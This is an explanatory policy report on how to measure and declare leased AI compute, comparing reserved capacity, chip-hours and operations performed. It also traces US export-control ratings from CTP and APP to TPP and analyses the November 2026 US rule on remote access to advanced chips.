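# Units for declaring rented AI compute: reserved capacity, chip-hours or operations performed

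## What a lease of AI compute transfers and three ways to measure it

"Compute" means the computing resources used to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Other chips are commonly compared with the Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). Data-centre operators link thousands of AI chips through fast networks into a cluster, which lets them share a single job, such as training one large model.

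*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI developers often rent chips because data centres are expensive to build and benefit from economies of scale. Under a cloud lease, the customer connects remotely and runs its own software on the provider's chips, for anything from a few seconds to many months. The chips stay in the provider's building and remain its property, and when the lease ends, the provider rents them to someone else. The lease therefore transfers the use of some chips for some time, without moving any chips across a border.

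A chip inventory, meaning a declared list of AI chips by type, number and location, doesn't record who is using the chips. A chip can work on a domestic project in January and a foreign one in February without any change to the inventory. Several proposals for international AI agreements would have states declare their hardware, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under monitoring that way. They also report that the research group Epoch AI, working without a treaty, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. When that company is a cloud provider, though, identifying the owner doesn't identify the user, because the chips may be working for any of its customers.

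Public data from cloud companies do not fill the gap. The OECD queries the public interfaces of seven large providers and can see which GPU models each zone offers, but not how many are installed. US export regulators have faced the same problem, and evidently found that knowing a chip's location was not enough. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China requires the final recipient to screen its users so that barred parties cannot access the chips remotely.

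### Three units and the facts that connect them

Heim and colleagues call what the customer gets a "compute budget", which is the computing power of the rented cluster multiplied by the length of access. The customer can use it for one long training run, for several short ones, or to answer users' queries with a finished model. It can also leave the chips idle. A declaration (a formal statement by a state or company of what it holds or supplies) could state the size of such a lease as reserved capacity, chip-hours or operations performed.

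Reserved capacity is the computing power a customer may use at a given moment, whether or not it does. It is a rate, in operations per second (OP/s), where an operation is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition:

reserved capacity = number of chips × peak rate per chip

A chip-hour is one AI chip made available to a customer for one hour. The speed of the chip plays no part in it:

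chip-hours = number of chips × hours

Operations performed are the arithmetic the chips really did. They need a further term, utilisation, which is the share of the peak rate that the customer's work achieves:

operations performed = number of chips × peak rate per chip × seconds × utilisation

In a rough comparison with electricity, reserved capacity is like the size of a building's grid connection in kilowatts, and operations performed are like the kilowatt-hours on its meter. Chip-hours are closer to a log of how many machines were available and for how long.

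Suppose a company leases 1,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak rate of about 989 trillion OP/s for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training, so the reserved capacity is 1,000 × 989 × 10^12, or roughly 10^18 OP/s. Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the lease covers 2.16 million chip-hours. Over the same period, about 7.8 million seconds, the cluster would perform 7.7 × 10^24 operations if it ran at its peak rate throughout, or about 3 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation.

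The three figures describe the same lease. Converting one into another requires two of three facts: the chip type, the dates and the utilisation.

| Conversion, in either direction | Facts it requires |
|---|---|
| Reserved capacity and chip-hours | Chip type, dates |
| Chip-hours and operations performed | Chip type, utilisation |
| Reserved capacity and operations performed | Dates, utilisation |

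Regulators already convert chip-hours to operations. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, calculates operations as C = N·L·H·U, where N is the number of hardware units, L the duration, H the peak rate and U the utilisation. It applies the formula to a language model whose published documentation lists 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak rate of 989 trillion OP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The chip type and hours came from the developer, but the utilisation was the Commission's assumption. The example gives no dates, so the size of the cluster can't be calculated from it.

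Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose the same formula for audits of cloud providers. If a provider cannot measure utilisation, they would let it apply a default percentage to the accelerator-hours it billed, or infer the total from power consumption.

### Where the peak rate comes from

Lockwood's *peak FLOPS* derives the figure of 989 trillion from the design of the chip. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, the parts that multiply matrices. Each core completes 512 paired multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, which count as 1,024 operations. The whole chip therefore performs 540,672 operations per cycle, or just over 989 trillion per second at 1.83 billion cycles per second.

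Even a count of operations depends on a convention. Chip makers generally count a multiply-and-add pair as two operations, but Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some measuring software counts it as one, which would halve the total.

Advertised peak rates can cause a larger error. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion OP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its cluster, explains that the figure assumes "sparsity" and that the value is half without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. As Lockwood points out, the chip does no more arithmetic than before. A provider that copied the advertised number into a declaration would declare twice its actual reserved capacity. Lower precision also raises the figure, since the H100's listed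 rate doubles again for 8-bit numbers. A peak rate means little unless it comes with its number format and the word "dense", the trade's term for a figure that excludes the sparsity shortcut.

Peak rates also rise with each chip generation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion OP/s for each GPU in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems. Leasing a thousand of these GPUs for 90 days again comes to 2.16 million chip-hours, but the reserved capacity is two and a half times as large. Ratings such as total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure, and conversions into "H100-equivalents" are meant to put different chips on one scale.

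### Why utilisation is the soft spot

No real workload runs at the peak rate for long. Epoch AI explains that chips wait for data from memory or from other chips, and that some work does not divide neatly among all the cores. The share of the peak rate achieved varies widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises developers to aim for more than 40% in training, and lists a small model that reached 57% on eight of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent training effort on newer hardware, reports 21% in steady running and 18% after allowing for the slow warm-up that followed each restart. At 18%, the 1,000-chip lease yields 1.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the figure at 40%.

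Running a finished model can use far less of a chip's computing capacity than training one. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compares two ways of serving the same audio model on a single H100. Utilisation was 0.096% with basic software and 9.95%, about a hundred times higher, with software that groups many requests together. In both cases, an hour on that chip counts as one chip-hour and the reserved capacity is the same. Only the number of operations differs, because of the customer's software, which the provider may know nothing about.

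Reported utilisation also depends on whether repeated work is counted. Developers often save memory in training by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training job on 256 GB200 GPUs whose reported utilisation rose from 26% to 33% once its operators counted the repeated work, close to the 34% measured by the chips' hardware counters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which an operator might declare a run of 10^25 operations while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The operator could be honestly leaving out repeated work, so a declaration in operations has to specify whether that work counts.

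### FLOP and FLOP/s

Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, a format that covers very large and very small values, so engineers often speak of floating-point operations, or FLOP. The plural "FLOPs" can mean a total, but "FLOPS", which is pronounced the same way, usually means floating-point operations per second, a rate. Supercomputing has long had a clearer notation. Netlib's *Terms*, a teaching slide, distinguishes "flops" from the rate "flop/s". Not everyone uses this notation. NVIDIA's specification table for the H100 uses both "teraFLOPS" and "teraFLOPs" for the same kind of rate, without defining either in its column headings.

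People do confuse rates of computing with totals. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* quotes someone who compared the human brain, at 10^16 "flops", with training the language model GPT-3, at 10^23 "flops", and concluded that GPT-3 had needed ten million times more computing than the brain. The brain figure is a rate and the GPT-3 figure is a total, so dividing the total by the rate gives ten million seconds. On those numbers, GPT-3's training took as much computing as a brain does in about four months.

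Confusing a rate of operations with a total in a rule could change who is covered by many orders of magnitude. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters able to provide more than 10^20 OP/s. If a later drafter reused that number for a limit on leases but wrote "10^20 FLOPs", the limit would allow a customer about 100,000 H100s if read as a rate, but a single H100 running at its peak would exhaust it in 28 hours if it were read as a total. The EU's AI Act used the ambiguous spelling until late in its drafting. The version quoted in Heim (2024), *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, set a training threshold "measured in FLOPs". The nearby phrase "cumulative amount of computation" made clear that this meant a total, but Heim still advised the EU to write "FLOP" or, better, "operations", which would also cover arithmetic on whole numbers. The Act as adopted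 spells out the unit as "floating point operations".

Even when the unit is spelled correctly, the drafter still has to choose between a total and a rate. Avellar and Grunewald match a total to questions about how much work a customer has done over a period, and a rate to limits on what a provider may make available at one moment. But a customer under a rate limit can keep going for years, and one under a total limit can train a model in stages at several providers, staying below the threshold at each. Heim and colleagues would have providers estimate both figures, because a customer who splits a run this way still needs a conspicuously large cluster at each provider.

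### Declaring a lease for a period

Customers cannot save unused chip-hours for later, because a chip that stands idle on Monday cannot run at twice its peak rate on Tuesday. A declared quantity therefore needs dates. The 2.16 million chip-hours in the example could also come from 90,000 H100s leased for one day, and at the same utilisation the number of operations would also be the same. Averaged over a 90-day reporting period, both leases come to 1,000 chips, although for that one day the second customer had ninety times the computing power of the first.

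A declaration of reserved capacity also needs dates, because customers add and drop chips during a lease. A lease can be measured with the method the Commission's guidelines use for a changing cluster, which divides the time into periods with a constant number of chips, applies the formula to each and adds the results.

### Three tests for a unit

An auditor must be able to check a lease declaration, whatever unit it uses. Providers already record which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours, because they bill for it, and Heim and colleagues judge those records very hard for customers to alter. The number of operations performed is harder to verify from outside. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), see no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with physical sensors around it, and list a count of active chip-hours among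 the alternatives.

The unit should also measure capacity accurately across a mix of old and new chips. If a provider replaces each H100 with one GB200 GPU, its capacity grows two and a half times, but its declared chip-hours stay the same.

Finally, the leases should match the chip inventory. For a provider that holds 10,000 chips, the hours leased, used internally and left idle over 90 days must add up to 21.6 million chip-hours. Reserved capacity can be checked the same way at any single moment, if the inventory lists each chip's peak rate. For operations, the inventory gives only a maximum, and a provider whose declared total is well below it may have hidden a customer or may just have had slow software.

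## Putting different chips on one scale: export-control ratings from CTP to TPP

A provider with a mixed fleet needs a rating for each chip to add up its reserved capacity, or to count an hour on a new chip as more than an hour on an old one. Export-control officials faced this problem long before companies rented AI chips through the cloud, because a rule that requires a licence for "powerful" computers has to put very different designs on one scale. US officials have used three such ratings: composite theoretical performance (CTP) in the 1990s, adjusted peak performance (APP) from 2006, and total processing performance (TPP), for AI chips, from 2023. All three are calculated from a machine's specifications rather than by timing it on a real task.

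### CTP and its rising limits

CTP dates from a time when most supercomputers were single machines. Its unit was the MTOPS, a million theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that dropped CTP for computers, still sets out the whole calculation, because some limits on individual microprocessors went on using it. (The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) The exporter first works out R, the rate at which each processing element completes operations, and then adjusts it for the length of the numbers in bits, WL:

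TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

The factor in brackets is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 5/12 for 8-bit. The last step adds the elements together, the fastest at full value and the others at a discount:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + ... + Cₙ × TPₙ

When processors share memory, C is normally 0.75, so ten processors rated at 1,000 MTOPS each total 1,000 + 9 × 750 = 7,750 MTOPS. When only data links connect them, C falls in steps to 0.30 beyond the 256th processor, and slow links reduce it further.

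*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how the limits rose. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence. The threshold rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and from 1996 it depended on the destination. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it rose in several steps from 7,000 MTOPS to 190,000 in 2002, almost a thousand times the 1992 level. By 2004 most new desktop computers reached between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold.

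No formula could have prevented that, since any fixed limit on a rate of computing loses its meaning as chips improve. But the government had no settled way of choosing a new number. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how the government chose the limit of 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. Manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit slightly above that. The accompanying report to Congress mentioned 22 military uses of such computers, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran at or below the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made a similar complaint about the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 and asked for a more thorough analysis.

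Clusters caused a different problem. According to GAO, engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. One was at a research centre in India, a country to which that limit applied. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". But officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, pointed out that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

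The CTP formula could add up linked processors, though crudely. But officials licensed machines one at a time, so a buyer could order a hundred ordinary computers, each below the limit, and connect them after delivery. A limit on cloud leases would have the same gap if it applied to each contract separately.

The number was also a poor guide to a single machine's performance. GAO reports that MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out memory retrieval times and the connections between components. Officials, academics and industry representatives who met in 1997 had found that delivered systems differed from their calculated ratings by a factor of two.

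Replacing the unit still took years. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that a 1995 Stanford study had already called MTOPS a poor benchmark for export control. But in 1997 Congress wrote the measure into a statute on reporting and notification. President Clinton concluded in January 2001 that no meaningful standard existed, but he kept the controls because the statute required them. A treaty on AI hardware could avoid this delay by putting its unit in a technical annex that the parties can amend without renegotiating the rest.

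### APP, a rating for scientific computing

The replacement came through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states at the time that coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members agreed on APP in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security said CTP was hard to calculate and overstated the value of arithmetic on short numbers. Manufacturers had added circuits for such arithmetic to cheap processors to handle sound and video, and these circuits inflated the processors' ratings for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

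APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + ... + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of such operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in "weighted teraflops" (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. A machine with a peak of one trillion operations per second therefore needed a licence if it used vector processors (0.9 WT), but not if it used other kinds (0.3 WT). The agency called 0.3 a rough approximation, based on how the two kinds of machine performed across a range of applications.

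This did not bring clusters of ordinary computers under export controls. Under the technical note to APP, exporters must not calculate a combined value for processors connected by a local network. One reason the agency gave for setting the limit where it did was that Chinese clusters were among the world's fastest computers. It had decided to concentrate on specialised machines that foreign buyers could not easily assemble themselves.

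Officials also had to restate old limits in the new unit, but there was no fixed conversion between MTOPS and WT. For several minor thresholds, they found a chip whose CTP matched the old number, calculated its APP and rounded up. The 6-MTOPS threshold corresponded roughly to an Intel 386, a 1980s processor, and became 0.00001 WT. A different reference chip could have produced a different limit. States that changed the unit of a lease declaration would face the same choice of reference chip for every earlier declaration they wanted to compare.

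APP's limits have risen too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records one increase, and by 2023 the limit was 29 WT and about to rise to 70 WT. The new unit did not improve the justification for each limit either. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for the first limit set in WT did not fully meet the law's requirements.

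APP can now rank AI chips in the wrong order, because it ignores arithmetic on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which most AI work uses. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 a 64-bit peak of 67 trillion OP/s and the newer B300 only about 1.3 trillion, because Nvidia cut back 64-bit arithmetic in a chip meant for AI. If both chips get the same weight in the formula, the B300's APP is about one-fiftieth of the H100's, although its 16-bit peak is two and a half times as high. The agency had removed arithmetic on short numbers from CTP as a distortion, but by the time of these chips it was the main thing export officials wanted to measure.

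### TPP, a rating for AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began to control AI chips using the measure "bits × TOPS", where TOPS means trillions of operations per second. Exporters complained that the rule did not define an operation, which left it unclear whether a multiply-and-add pair counted as one operation or two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepted the complaint and replaced the measure with TPP:

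TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The peak rate must be the one for dense calculations. If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter calculates TPP for each and declares the highest. An H100 completes about 495 trillion 16-bit steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800.

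TPP discounts short number formats more heavily than CTP did. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Under CTP's word-length factor, such a chip's 8-bit rating would be two-thirds higher than its 16-bit rating. Under TPP the two ratings are equal, because the rate doubles and the bit length halves. As long as chips follow that pattern, the choice of which format to declare doesn't affect their TPP.

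Recent chips no longer follow it. The table applies the TPP rule to the manufacturers' published peak speeds, in trillions of dense operations per second. The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.

| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | TPP | H100-equivalents at 16 bits | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 1,248 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
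| Nvidia H100, H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 15,800 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | none | 20,900 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

The B200 and the B300 have the same peak speeds in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but the B300 is 50% faster in 4-bit arithmetic. Under the best-format rule, that difference alone gives the B300 a TPP of 60,000, compared with 40,000 for the B200. A customer who trains a model with 16-bit numbers gets no more arithmetic from the B300 than from the B200.

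Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, departs further from the pattern. Its 8-bit peak is more than four times its 16-bit peak, so its TPP is more than twice what the 16-bit figure would give. Nvidia also quotes a 4-bit rate of 50,000 trillion operations per second for running trained models, which relies on hardware that compresses data as it works. If regulators accepted that rate as a dense peak, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000.

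As a result, nobody can calculate a chip's 16-bit rate from its TPP alone. Dividing by 16 gives the correct 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, but it gives 3,750 for the B300, whose actual rate is 2,500, and 8,750 for Rubin, whose actual rate is 4,000. An inventory that listed only TPP would overstate how fast its newer chips could do 16-bit training, so it would also need to list each chip's peak rate in each format.

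Chips with the same model name can have different ratings. The B200s that Nvidia sells on eight-GPU boards each have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOPS instead of 2,500, which gives each a TPP of 36,000.

### H100-equivalents and what both measures omit

Public inventories of AI chips, such as Epoch AI's figures for companies and data centres, more often use H100-equivalents. The unit is easy to picture, but it has no legal definition, and whoever does the conversion must choose a number format. A thousand Rubin chips are about 4,000 H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit performance and 8,800 by peak 8-bit performance or TPP. Two analysts could therefore publish correct figures for the same building that differ by a factor of two. The choice hardly matters for chips up to the B200, so older inventories are easier to compare than new ones will be.

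Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic peaks as the H100, and so the same TPP, but Nvidia lists its memory bandwidth at 4.8 trillion bytes per second against the H100's 3.35 trillion. Chips that serve a language model to users often spend more time waiting for memory than calculating, so the H200 is better for that work. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under the 2023 limits, has about 15% of the H100's TPP but about 20% more memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

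TPP also leaves out interconnect, the links through which chips exchange data. Fast links let the 72 B200s in one of Nvidia's racks work almost as a single processor, but their total TPP is 72 times that of one chip, the same as for 72 unconnected B200s. The 2022 rule did include a limit on link speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same AI arithmetic rates but slower links, and the 2023 rule then brought both under export control.

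Software can matter more than either, as shown by the hundredfold difference between two ways of serving one audio model on an H100. No hardware rating could fully capture that effect, but ratings based on benchmarks capture some of it because they run real programs.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced CTP, it considered including bandwidth in the formula. Proposals since 1999 had ranged from simply counting processors to formulas that included memory and interconnect bandwidth. The Bureau concluded that all of them raised problems of definition or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. That objection is weaker today, since makers of AI chips routinely publish memory bandwidth. But combining bandwidth with arithmetic in one number would still require weights, and the right weights for training differ from those for serving users. A second number beside TPP is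 easier to defend, and US regulators have since added one.

### Adding up shipments in TPP

CTP and APP served mainly to decide whether a particular machine needed a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, used TPP to add up whole countries' purchases. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule placed most countries in a middle tier and gave each a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. An exception let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips. Both conversions imply about 15,800 TPP per chip, so the "high-end chip" was an H100.

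A quota in TPP covers fewer chips with each generation. The 790 million TPP would have allowed about 19,800 B200s, 13,200 B300s or 5,600 Rubins. The unit is meant to have this effect, since a quota of 50,000 chips of any kind would have allowed more computing power every year. But the best-format rule overcorrects for some work. A country that filled its quota with Rubins would have less than half the 16-bit computing power of one that filled it with H100s.

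The rule also set limits as shares of a company's total TPP. Under one authorisation, a US cloud company could place no more than half its AI computing power outside the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, as Perkins Coie explains. To check these shares, an auditor needs the rating of every relevant chip the company owns, wherever the chip is.

Some chips in a country would not have counted against that country's quota, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the example of a company that first buys chips under ordinary licences, which count against the host country's allocation. If the company later obtains its own authorisation, its further purchases count against a separate company allocation. A country's running total would therefore have covered only certain licensed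 exports, and an inspector who counted the chips installed there could have found far more.

Nobody had to comply with the quotas. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the Commerce Department told its enforcement officials on May 13, 2025 not to apply the rule, two days before compliance was due. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that a new rule formally rescinded most of the earlier one on November 19, 2026. The new rule still uses TPP, setting a threshold of 12 million for remote access by certain foreign customers.

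The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, lets officials review exports of some AI chips to China case by case, where previously they presumed refusal. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 billion bytes per second. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 billion bytes per second.

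The rule also caps a product's exports to China and Macau at 50% of its US sales, measured in aggregate TPP. Paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) of the regulation sets this measure and covers US shipments from the product's launch until the licence application. The rule's introduction describes the cap as a comparison of shipments, which suggests counting chips, but the regulation is the operative text.

For a single model the two methods agree, because every unit has the same rating, which cancels out. They can differ if one application covers several models. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 H200s and 100,000 A100s to US customers. If officials apply the cap to each model, the company can export 50,000 of each. If they add up the TPP of both, the cap is about 1.04 billion TPP, enough for about 66,000 H200s if the company exports no A100s. The phrase "the same advanced computing commodities" in the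 regulation favours the first reading without quite excluding the second. Lease declarations would need to specify whether the limit applies to each chip model or to the pooled total.

The January rule shows how an auditor can check a rating. Before each shipment, an independent US laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth, and may test a representative sample to do so. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. An inspector could test chips from a cloud provider's racks in much the same way, and would need to test each version of a chip only once.

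### What counts as one chip

All of this depends on an agreed definition of a chip. A B200 has two dies, pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, joined in one package. Nvidia at first counted each package as one GPU, so it called a rack with 72 of them the GB200 NVL72. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this had been a mistake and that Nvidia would count dies from then on. The company announced the first Rubin rack, which also has 72 two-die packages, as the NVL144. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and renamed the rack the NVL72.

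A provider that leased out this rack for 90 days would declare 155,520 chip-hours if it counted packages and 311,040 if it counted dies. Weighting the hours by TPP removes the difference, provided that the count and the rating both refer to packages or both refer to dies. The rack's total is about 10 million TPP whether it is calculated as 72 packages at 140,000 each or 144 dies at 70,000 each. Multiplying the number of dies by the rating per package would double the total.

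Limits on individual chips have no such protection. The TPP formula adds together all the processing units on an "integrated circuit", and US export rules recognise a "multichip integrated circuit" made of several dies, so the B200 has a single rating of 40,000. But the January 2026 rule also refers to "other ICs on the same package", which implies that one package can hold several integrated circuits. If each B200 die counted separately, it would have a TPP of 20,000 and half the package's memory bandwidth, which would put it below both of that rule's limits. The simplest way for a declaration to avoid this ambiguity is to define a chip as one package and list the number of dies in it.

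## Reserved capacity: the US remote-access rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has regulated some cloud leases by the capacity they supply. A company needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing power to customers from China or certain other places.

US export rules did not previously cover such leases. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through a cloud fell outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) cites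 an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million.

The agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule brings the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, although the agency normally drafts chip-export rules itself. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule covers customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or any of the more than 20 countries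 under a US arms embargo, which include China, Iran and North Korea.

### How an export rule reaches a lease

Export licences normally concern goods that move, but leasing computing power does not move any chips. The new provision, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, addresses this partly by requiring the supplier to ask, before it ships the chips, what computing power the data centre will provide and to whom.

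The provision in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also applies if a data centre starts supplying "significant volumes of compute" to covered customers after its chips arrive. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must then obtain a licence. A new contract can therefore require an export licence even if no chips move.

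Suppose an operator installs 5,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 600 of them to a Chinese company. Those 600 chips have a total TPP of about 9.5 million, which is below the threshold. Renting the company another 200 would bring the total to 12.7 million, and the operator would need a licence. The operator therefore has to keep a running total for as long as it has covered customers. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

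### What 12 million TPP buys

Licence applicants calculate an exported item's aggregate TPP by adding up the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to the bureau's instructions in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations from August 2026. The instructions predate the remote-access rule, but the same method works for a lease.

The table converts the threshold into a number of chips, using TPP ratings calculated from manufacturers' peak speeds. The last column shows how many 16-bit operations those chips would perform in a year at 40% utilisation.

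| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 15,800 | 758 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia B200 | 40,000 | 300 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 200 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 4.3 × 10^24 |

From the A100 to the B200, the limit works as a capacity limit should, because a customer gets fewer of the faster chips but the same amount of arithmetic. A customer renting B300s or Rubins gets less 16-bit arithmetic, because TPP rates each chip by its best number format. A Rubin customer that trains in 8-bit numbers has no such shortfall. A group of 85 Rubins would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 8-bit operations a year, about the same as 758 H100s.

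The H100 figure also depends on rounding. The chip's TPP is about 15,831 when calculated from its design, which puts 758 of them just short of the 12 million limit. Nvidia's published 8-bit peak, which is rounded, gives a TPP of 15,832, which puts 758 of them slightly over. One chip hardly matters for security, but an operator that wants to stay just below a legal threshold needs a single official rating for each chip model.

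For newer hardware, the threshold is only a few racks. A covered customer could rent four of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks of B200s (11.5 million TPP) or two of B300s (8.6 million) without triggering the requirement. One rack of Rubins (10.1 million) would also stay under the threshold, but two would exceed it. If regulators accepted Nvidia's higher 4-bit rate for Rubin, one rack would count as 14.4 million TPP and exceed the threshold.

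### Which chips count together

In a lease, "aggregate" could mean all the chips that covered customers can use at one moment, or all the chips they have rented over some period. Morrison Foerster describes the test as whether "access" exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, and neither it nor Wiley attaches a period to the threshold. The bureau describes its target as a "computing power level" that companies could use to train or run advanced models, and a level is measured at a given time.

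The unit supports the same conclusion. TPP is a rate, so adding it up makes sense only for chips that are available at the same time. Suppose an operator rents the same 100 H100s to a different Chinese company each month. Covered customers never have more than 1.6 million TPP at once, but the year's twelve contracts add up to 19 million, because the sum counts every chip twelve times. Adding up TPP over time made more sense under the AI Diffusion Rule. One of its exceptions had an annual maximum, and buyers who used it had to tell the bureau when they reached that maximum, according to a summary on JD Supra. The exception covered deliveries, and a chip delivered in January still counts toward the buyer's capacity in December, while a chip whose lease ended in January does not.

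As the two law firms state it, the threshold also has no minimum duration. On a literal reading, an hour of access to 800 H100s would exceed it, just as a year would.

It is less clear from the wording whether the limit applies to each customer or to all covered customers together. The bureau's introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site, each has 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million. The operator needs a licence only if the limit is pooled. Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies" and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. That advice makes most sense if the total is pooled, and a cautious operator would assume that it is.

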